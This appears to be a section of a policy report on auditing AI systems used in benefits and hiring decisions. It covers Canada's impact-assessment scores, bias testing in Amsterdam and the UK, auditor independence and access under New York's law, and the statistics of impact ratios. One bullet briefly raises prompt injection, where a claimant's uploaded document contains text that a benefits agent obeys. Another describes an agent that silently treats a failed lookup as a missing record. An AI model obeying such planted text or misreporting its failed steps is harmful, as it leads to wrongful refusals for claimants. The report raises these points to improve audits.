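At every level, the department must test for bias before launch, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. From level II up, it must also notify people that it uses automation and publish at least a summary of the expert review. Officials complete the assessment when they begin designing the system and again before they put it to use, so that the published version describes what they built.

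The step from level II to level III matters most to a benefits agency, because a person must then make the final decision. That requirement gives officials a reason to prefer a lower score, which is the incentive the Dutch auditors noticed. At level I, no outside expert reviews the system.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department approve the assessment and sign a report confirming that the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary. Signing would make the official accountable for the assessment's answers, but would not verify that they are true.

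### Scoring a benefits agent

Suppose a department wants to use the benefits agent from the first section for disability claims. The agent would gather the evidence and recommend approval or denial to a caseworker, so Canada's directive covers it. The scores below are rough estimates for this hypothetical agent, but the maximum scores are real.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Estimated score | Main reason |
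|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 | Many claimants have disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 | An outside company built the model |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 | The model's reasoning is hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 | The decision concerns one benefit |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 | A wrong refusal can leave someone without income |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 | Claims contain medical and financial records |
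| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 | |

A score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the agent at level III. A caseworker must make the final decision, and the head of the department must approve the system. Suppose the department earns 62 mitigation points for measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy protections. The score falls by 15% to 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, and the agent drops to level II. The directive would no longer require a person to make the final decision. If the department removed the caseworker, it would have to repeat the assessment, and the score would probably rise. But while the caseworker remains, a single mitigation point can determine whether the same agent is at level II or level III.

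Missing information can have the same effect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department earns no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. A department that rents its model may not know what data the model learned from or how the provider tested it for bias. If such gaps took 12 points off the estimate above, the agent would score 84, just under 50%, and fall to level II without any mitigation credit. A better rule would give unknown answers the highest risk score, which would also encourage departments to demand the information from vendors.

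The questionnaire is reasonably good on the consequences of a decision. It covers how long a refusal lasts, whether the department can reverse it, and how the system performs for people with different characteristics, and all of that matters equally for an agent. Its weakness is in how the agent reaches its result. The risk areas and their descriptions leave out several things that an assessor would need to know:

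- **Tools and permissions.** Reading a database is less dangerous than suspending a payment. The section on the system covers its "capabilities", but an official could answer that in a sentence without listing what the agent may do unsupervised.
- **Different treatment along the way.** The agent may ask one claimant for a missing medical letter and recommend refusing another with the same gap. A question about bias in the data would not reveal this.
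- **Repeatability.** The agent may recommend approval on one run and denial on the next. The assessor should run the same claims several times and record how often the recommendation changes.
- **Instructions in documents.** A claimant's upload may contain text that the agent obeys. The questionnaire does cover the risk of exploitation in general, but a department could consider only ordinary hacking.
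- **Failed steps.** If a database does not respond, the agent might stop, try again or write the summary as if the claimant had no record there. Only the last of these is likely to produce a wrong refusal that looks well founded.

Adding these questions would help, but officials would have to run the agent to answer most of them. The 2024 review proposed asking departments to name the developer and describe the model, which would help identify the system but give little information about how it behaves when processing a claim.

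### Two tests that found bias

Welfare authorities in Amsterdam and the United Kingdom ran their systems and compared the results for different groups. Both systems were conventional models for detecting suspicious claims, not language model agents.

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to select welfare applications to investigate for possible error or fraud. MIT Technology Review examined the project with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The developers did not let the model use nationality or gender, but the first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The team reweighted the training cases, and the difference largely disappeared when they tested the model again.

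The city then tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it later that year.

The testing of Smart Check worked even though the product failed. Investigators could establish whether a flagged application had a problem, so the team could count wrong flags for each group. It repeated the count after the correction and again on live cases. If the city had stopped after the second test, it would have had a reassuring report and would not have found that the model treated a different set of people unfairly on live cases. The city had also decided beforehand what the model should achieve. Because Smart Check was still a pilot, officials could drop it without dismantling a service that depended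 on it.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments of the main working-age benefit, Universal Credit. In an internal fairness analysis from February 2024, which the Guardian reported on that December, DWP found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality, meaning that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. DWP nevertheless saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision, but that safeguard depends on whether staff correct the model's errors or follow its selections.

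This analysis covered a narrower set of questions, because DWP could compare groups only where it had usable information about claimants. It had not analysed race, sex or religion. Outside pressure also mattered. A parliamentary committee had pressed DWP to report on how its fraud models affect different groups, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP had blacked out which groups fared worse, so readers could see that disparities existed but could not check how serious they were.

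A department could test a benefits agent in a similar way, but it would have to define more kinds of error. A fraud model can only flag a claim wrongly or fail to flag one it should, while an agent may also ask for an unnecessary document, leave out a relevant one or recommend the wrong result. The department would need a record of every request and recommendation, and a sample of claims that experienced caseworkers had decided without seeing the agent's work.

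### Language models in benefits

The registers make it hard to tell whether a language model is used in handling a claim. Das and colleagues found that language processing, large language models and generative AI were the most commonly reported technical capabilities in Canada's register. Yet the register lists the Employment Insurance system described above as a machine learning tool that predicts which cases need no recalculation, and nothing in its entry suggests that it works like an agent. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also holds assessments for automation in veterans' disability and mental health benefits, but Veterans Affairs Canada released both before 2025.

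Language models are more likely to enter benefits decisions through general office assistants. Several Canadian departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, an assistant built on language models, and the register lists it. An officer could paste a claimant's file into such an assistant and ask for a summary. Under the Government of Canada's guide, the directive would cover that use, but the register entry would not show that anyone had used the assistant on a claim.

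Nevada's system for unemployment appeals is a clearer example of a language model designed for benefit decisions. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that the state's employment department had hired Google to build it. The system would read the transcript of a hearing and draft a recommendation for a human referee to review. M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to this system and the federal inventories would not list it, even though unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state programme.

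A register could close part of this gap by listing uses as well as products. CANChat would then have one entry for drafting emails and another for summarising benefit claims, and only the second would need an impact assessment. Departments would have to find out what their staff use general assistants for, perhaps by sampling the assistants' logs. This would take more work than listing software purchases, but purchase records do not show whether a language model processed a claimant's file before an officer refused the claim.

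## Choosing the auditor and getting access

A Canadian department that assesses its own benefits system can look up its own records. Local Law 144 instead requires an employer to use an outside auditor with no ties to the employer or the vendor. The auditor still usually depends on one of them for its fee and on both for the data.

### New York's auditors

The city's independence rule covers only an auditor's ties to the tool and the two companies, and doesn't require a licence, training or experience. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* correctly points out that anyone without such ties can in theory claim to be an independent auditor. DCI does have an interest in stricter requirements, because it is one of the busiest auditors under the law and recommends industrial and organisational psychologists, the profession it employs.

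For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They learned that some employers had read the rule even more loosely and carried out early audits in-house, arguing that another department of the same company counted as independent. The ban on auditors who work for the employer seems to rule this out, but nobody approves auditors in advance.

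The market for auditors is small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in the 44 reports they collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced 20% of the reports and BABL AI another 16%, so three firms account for more than half. Where the researchers found reports for both 2023 and 2024, almost all of the later ones came from the same auditor as the earlier ones. One auditor grades tools against its own standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. That may be weak evidence of leniency, since a client with a failing grade could have kept the audit off its website.

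Many of these firms sell more than audits. Groves and colleagues found four kinds of service: preparing a client's data for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising the client on fixing problems, and certifying that someone else's audit was done properly. Two interviewees said advice was more lucrative than the audit, which a client buys once a year at most. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no explicit equivalent.

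The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should also advise its client. Some saw no conflict. Others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors because they also gave advice. One auditor argued that working closely with clients had improved their record-keeping and therefore the audit. This is a reasonable point about companies with messy data, but a client could get the same benefit by hiring one firm to organise the records and another to audit them.

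Auditors also lack a shared standard for the work itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, derives its criteria partly from the text of the law and partly from their own experience. Another firm told Groves and colleagues that it combined an international assurance standard with draft criteria from another auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify whether a bias audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Two competent auditors could reach different results on the supermarket's hiring agent if one examined only the final ranking and the other also examined which candidates the agent had questioned.

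### Who controls the data

The calculations in a bias audit are simple, but getting the records they require is harder, since the law places its duties on the employer while the vendor often holds the data. The city had a practical reason for placing the duties on employers, because most vendors are probably based outside its jurisdiction.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the audit team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Auditors often get a restricted database connection that shows only the data considered relevant.

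This gives the audited companies some control over the result. The same auditor said that the city's guidance barely mentions sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another said that some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access to their records only after early results indicated a problem. An auditor whose first sample looks good may therefore never see the rest.

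Some clients had never collected the data an audit needs on candidates' sex or ethnicity, and concluded that their tool could not be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess the missing data, but interviewees said the practice continues, often from candidates' names. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is divided roughly that way. An auditor can't calculate a selection rate for women from that assumption, because it doesn't show which of the selected candidates were women.

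These accounts show how access fails, but not how often it does. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part.

### Does it matter who pays?

An employer or vendor chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. It is hard to tell whether this makes New York's auditors lenient, because nobody repeats their audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the same arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

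Gujarat already had several safeguards that New York lacks. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed the certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing false reports could lose their certificates. Yet auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

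The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a different system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
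3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%, which implies a remaining rate of about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

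The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and those with the highest readings made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the plants expecting that the regulator would now receive accurate reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants risked the most severe punishment.

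This is good evidence that certifying auditors and limiting repeat appointments may not be enough when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the researchers introduced the remedies as a package and argue that they depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks.

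Gujarat had a legal pollution limit and could close a plant that exceeded it, whereas Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools. New York's auditors therefore have less reason to make a ratio look better than it is, and many published audits contain ratios below 0.8. Auditors still face some pressure, because most of those Groves and colleagues interviewed said that clients cared about the four-fifths rule, which matters in ordinary discrimination law. But without a legal limit, even honest audits might not lead employers to fix their tools.

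Back-checks would also need a different design. In Gujarat, auditors took their own samples, and checkers could return to the same chimney. A New York auditor usually works with a file that the client or vendor prepared. A second auditor given the same file could catch an arithmetic error but not a biased selection of applicants. To detect the bias, they would have to draw the records again from the vendor's database.

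The city could try this without a large programme by collecting a fee from employers, assigning auditors from a qualified pool and having a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits. For the 44 published reports, that would have meant about nine repeats. Random assignment might give an employer an auditor who knows little about its type of tool, so the city would need to set minimum qualifications or divide the pool by expertise. It would also need to know which employers had to take part, which null compliance makes hard to determine.

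### Two European designs

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) describes the purpose of these audits as checking that platforms apply their content moderation policies. They do not cover hiring or credit decisions, but the Act is a useful example because it regulates auditors much more closely than New York does.

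Article 37 of the Act requires auditors to have proven expertise. They may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so in the 12 months after it. Their fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, so access does not depend on the platform's goodwill. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations.

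The management consultancies that offered platform audits were not doing any audits under Local Law 144 when Groves and colleagues conducted their interviews. Platforms are much larger clients, and each has a clear duty to buy an audit every year. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, so the incentive that Duflo and colleagues tested remains. The Act's ban on result-dependent fees does not remove it, because an auditor paid a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract.

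For hiring, benefits and credit, the EU chose self-assessment instead. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of these systems will use a procedure called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the AI system's technical documentation against the rules for high-risk AI, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can sell the system.

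Internal control avoids the access problem because the provider has its own instructions, test results and logs, although a provider that rents its language model may lack information about that model. But the company with the most to gain from a favourable assessment carries it out. National authorities can check the work later, but they will first need a reason to look at a particular system and staff who can understand it.

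### California's voluntary audits

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who audit AI systems. The laws don't require companies to have their systems audited, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of the laws, calls that law a "voluntary flexible framework".

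The first law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the controls that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. The main rules are:

- An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although an ordinary fee from the client is acceptable.
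- An auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- A person who had material responsibility for the audited matter as the client's employee must wait 12 months before joining the audit.
- The auditor's report must state any material gaps in the evidence or access it received, and suggest remedies for the deficiencies it found where appropriate.
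- The auditor must keep the evidence for its results for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants can meet some of these requirements by following their profession's rules. The state can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register.

The second law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), adds an optional designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must develop the criteria by 1 January 2028. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Under the law, no company has to hire one of them or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

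The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, opposed the second law. It argued that California was setting up official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit, and that the law lacked firm minimum qualifications for auditors, such as a record of comparable work. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively because of the mention of audits in lawsuits. The complaint about qualifications is fair, though the agency could still set minimums in its criteria. The Alliance would prefer that companies assess their own systems, which would increase the conflict of interest.

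California bars auditors from auditing their own work, a disputed question that New York left to the auditors. The requirement to disclose gaps in access is also an improvement, although the report goes to the client and the law does not require anyone to publish it. But California has mostly adopted the kind of safeguards that Gujarat already had when 29% of its audits were false. California has a register of auditors and a way to remove bad ones, but it does not assign auditors at random or back-check their work.

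### Three layers of access to an agent

With a scoring model like that of pymetrics, an auditor could do a great deal with one table of applicants, scores and outcomes. DCI Consulting argues that expertise in AI has "no meaningful relevance" to New York's bias audits, which is plausible for calculating selection rates. But that expertise will be relevant when an auditor has to find out why an agent asked one candidate a question and not another.

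The evidence about the supermarket's hiring agent is spread over three companies.

| Layer | What it contains | Questions it can answer | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's records | Job requirements, applications, rankings, hiring decisions, any data on sex and race | Which groups advanced? How often did recruiters depart from the ranking? | How the agent arrived at a ranking |
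| The vendor's instructions and tools | Instructions to the model, tool permissions, thresholds, logs of each step | Whom did the agent question? What did it look up, and what failed? | Whether the underlying model changed without the vendor's knowledge |
| The model provider's weights and version history | The model's learned parameters, dates and descriptions of updates | Which model handled each application? Can an auditor rerun an old one? | Whether the supermarket's hiring was fair |

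Suppose the agent ranks a woman with ten years of shop management experience 640th, and she complains. The supermarket's records show the ranking and the rejection email. They may show that similar men ranked higher, but not why. The vendor's log might show that the agent found no dates beside her last job and moved on, but asked a man with the same gap for his dates. The agent's instructions might account for this, for example if they limit questions to cases where a candidate "looks promising". If they don't, the auditor would want to know whether the provider had updated the model between the two applications.

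Most of the useful evidence about an agent's behaviour is therefore in the second layer, which a New York employer has no automatic right to see. Access to the model's weights matters less. With the weights, an auditor could rerun a model after its provider had withdrawn it, or examine its internals for signs that it infers a candidate's sex. But such work is difficult, and a provider will rarely give its most valuable asset to a customer's customer. A dated list of model versions is much easier to supply and shows which version was running at the time, which auditors need to know more often. A vendor that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can store the exact version and give the auditor access itself.

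The employer has the most bargaining power before it buys the agent, so the auditor's needs should go into the purchase contract. Its terms should require the vendor to:

- log every run in full, including the text the agent received, its messages to candidates, its use of tools and any failed steps, and keep the logs until the audit and any likely complaints are over;
- link each run to the applicant's record, so that the auditor can compare what the agent did with the hiring outcome;
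- let the employer's auditor see the logs, instructions and tool settings despite any non-disclosure agreement, provided the auditor keeps them confidential;
- give the auditor a complete list of runs from which to draw its own sample;
- provide a test copy with the same configuration as the live agent, which cannot send messages to real candidates;
- record the model version used in each run, and obtain the dates of updates from the model provider.

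The auditor also needs its own agreement with the employer. The agreement should fix the fee in advance, make it payable whatever the result, and require the report to list any evidence the auditor requested but did not receive. Without that list, a reader could mistake an audit of the supermarket's spreadsheet for an audit of the agent.

A large supermarket chain might get these terms, but a shop with 30 employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. An auditor who then tests the agent from outside without permission may face legal trouble. Groves and colleagues warn that US law against unauthorised computer access leaves auditors exposed, and they call for clear legal protection. Lawmakers could solve both problems by requiring vendors to give any customer's auditor access to their logs and a test copy of the agent, much as the Digital Services Act already requires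 platforms to give access to their data.

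## Measuring outcomes by group

Once an auditor has the records, the bias audit that Local Law 144 requires consists mostly of division. The hard part is deciding which people, jobs and employers to count together, and New York's published audits show how much the results depend on that decision.

### The calculation

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

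selection rate = applicants selected ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, and the women's impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. New York's auditors calculate ratios for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

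Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The median is a poor substitute for the real cut-off. Suppose the supermarket chain's agent scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 500 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is then 1.0. But the chain's recruiter sees only the top 200 applicants. If those are 70 women and 130 men, 7% of the women and 13% of the men reach the recruiter, and the ratio at that cut-off is 0.07 ÷ 0.13 = 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend comparing the groups at every point in the range of scores.

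A low ratio can also be luck, especially when few people applied. The usual check is a z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is their combined selection rate. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. For the 50 men and 38 women selected in the example above, p is 0.44 and z is 1.71, which is not significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z is 5.4, but the impact ratio is still 0.76.

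Bommasani and colleagues, following guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. New York requires the rates and ratios but not the significance test.

The federal government is abandoning its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of its likely intent. The EEOC has since submitted its proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.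 The National Law Review reported in July that the agency expected the change to take effect in January 2027.

New York's audits do not depend on the guidelines, since the city's own rules define the impact ratio. Employers may also still face lawsuits over unequal outcomes, according to a lawyers' analysis in Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). A separate federal plan could affect the city more directly. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from a report that large employers file with the EEOC every year, and the administration wants to abolish that requirement, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). If it does, the city may need its own categories.

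### What the published audits contain

Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Every low ratio came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The others showed no clear pattern.

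*Null Compliance* reports a far more reassuring result, with only nine of 386 published ratios below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 53% is a share of audits rather than of ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. An audit with one low ratio out of 30 counts toward the 53% as a whole audit, but its other 29 ratios make the share of low ratios look small. The nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine of the 13 reports.

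Employers also choose what to publish. One took its report down before the researchers began their search, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Auditors in a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. An employer with a bad result may prefer to break the city's law than publish it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case might cost much more, and the published ratios could be evidence in it. The researchers could not rule out measurement errors either. They thought it possible but unlikely that almost no employer in their sample used a tool with a low ratio.

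Some ratios are missing because the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios in the *Null Compliance* sample for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exception is statistically sound because one or two decisions can swing a tiny group's ratio. But a vendor could often combine several years of records until the group is large enough to measure.

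A few of the published figures have little or no connection to real applicants. Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that generated its applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually be about the same for every group, however biased the tool is. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Invented applicants can be useful if the real tool evaluates them, as in controlled tests, but random scores don't test the tool at all.

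Auditors also calculated the impact ratio differently. The ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it cannot be more than 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI Consulting's audits of tools from HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software. Because of how DCI combined data, its comparison group was not always the most selected one. Another auditor seems to have ignored groups below 2% when choosing the comparison group, but still published their ratios. A ratio of 0.85 may therefore mean different things in different audits.

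### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors exclude them when calculating the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues show how much this could matter by calculating a lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group:

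lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group being measured, that group's selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected them all and highest when it selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the top group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

If a tool selected 90 of a group's 200 known applicants and the top group's selection rate is 0.50, the reported impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, which looks fine. But suppose there are another 300 applicants of unknown race. If they all belong to this group, its selection rate could be as low as 90 ÷ 500 = 0.18 if none of them were selected, or as high as 390 ÷ 500 = 0.78 if all of them were. With the top group's rate still at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.56.

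Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8, but the true ratios were not necessarily that low. Gerchick and colleagues call their bounds "demonstrative" because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. The calculation also keeps the top group's selection rate fixed at 0.50. At the upper end of the example, the group would have the highest selection rate, so its true impact ratio would be 1, not 1.56.

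More information or stronger assumptions narrow the range, as the same example shows.

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 300 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| The tool selected 150 of them | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| A fifth of them belong to the group, as among applicants of known race | 0.69 | 1.15 |

When Gerchick and colleagues applied the assumption in the last row to the real audits, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell from 70% to 28%. But earlier research on how employers collect data on race made them doubt that people who withhold their race have the same racial mix as people who state it.

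The middle row needs no assumption about who withholds their race. The auditor already has the tool's decision on every applicant, so counting how many applicants of unknown race it selected takes a few minutes. New York does not require this count. Requiring it would be an easy improvement and would show whether the tool treats people who withhold their race differently from those who state it.

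### Pooling jobs and employers

New York's law lets an auditor combine records from all the employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all from DCI Consulting's audits of HireVue tools. They could not establish why, though pooled data is a plausible explanation. Someone applying to Burlington cannot tell how many of the people in its audit applied there.

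Pooling can also hide adverse impact completely. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

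Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and the pooled audit shows perfect equality.

Pooling jobs can also cause the opposite error, showing a disparity that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants for the warehouse job and 20% for the finance job, whatever their group. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 900 apply for the warehouse job and 100 for the finance job, and in group B those numbers are reversed. The pooled selection rates are 56% for group A and 24% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43.

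Bommasani and colleagues found the first kind of error in records for 1,746 positions from pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests. With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The vendor's own researchers had earlier published a pooled analysis in which they also found no cause for concern.

The researchers then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants from the group had stated their race. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence to flag a position and is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

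| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

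Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants made up 10.6% of the positions tested but received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for general readers, describes the 25.87% figure as 26% of Black *applicants*. Black women's applications were even more concentrated, with 43.8% going to the 8.5% of positions that had adverse impact on Black women.

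If the tool had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants the number is 29,320.

Even combining positions by occupation hid most of these disparities. Bommasani and colleagues found that only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, with 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. An auditor might have expected a clean result because the games did not directly show anyone's race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

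These results come from one vendor with an unusual product, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Adverse impact is also not automatically illegal, because an employer may be able to justify a selection method that serves a business need. That justification depends on the particular job, and a pooled ratio doesn't show which jobs have adverse impact. New York's published guidance seems to merge all of a vendor's records in its example calculation, but Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate a ratio for each position instead.

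Splitting the data by position can leave too few applicants to test reliably. A position with 25 Black applicants is too small, and an auditor who tests only large positions will miss any disparity there. The best report would give the pooled ratio alongside the results and number of applicants for each position.

### People whom every employer rejects

Even a careful audit of every position would miss that one vendor's software repeatedly rejects the same applicant at different employers. Each employer has a record of one rejection, and only the vendor can see that all the rejections concern the same person.

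Bommasani and colleagues could follow individuals across applications because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identity number. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere even if employers decide independently. If three employers each reject half of their applicants at random, one in eight people who apply to all three will be rejected by all of them. The researchers calculated this kind of baseline from the positions' actual rejection rates. The real share of people rejected everywhere was higher than this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

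They then ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share rejected everywhere closely matched the baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States and measured whether employers called back, but it suggests that the excess comes from sharing a vendor rather than from job hunting in general.

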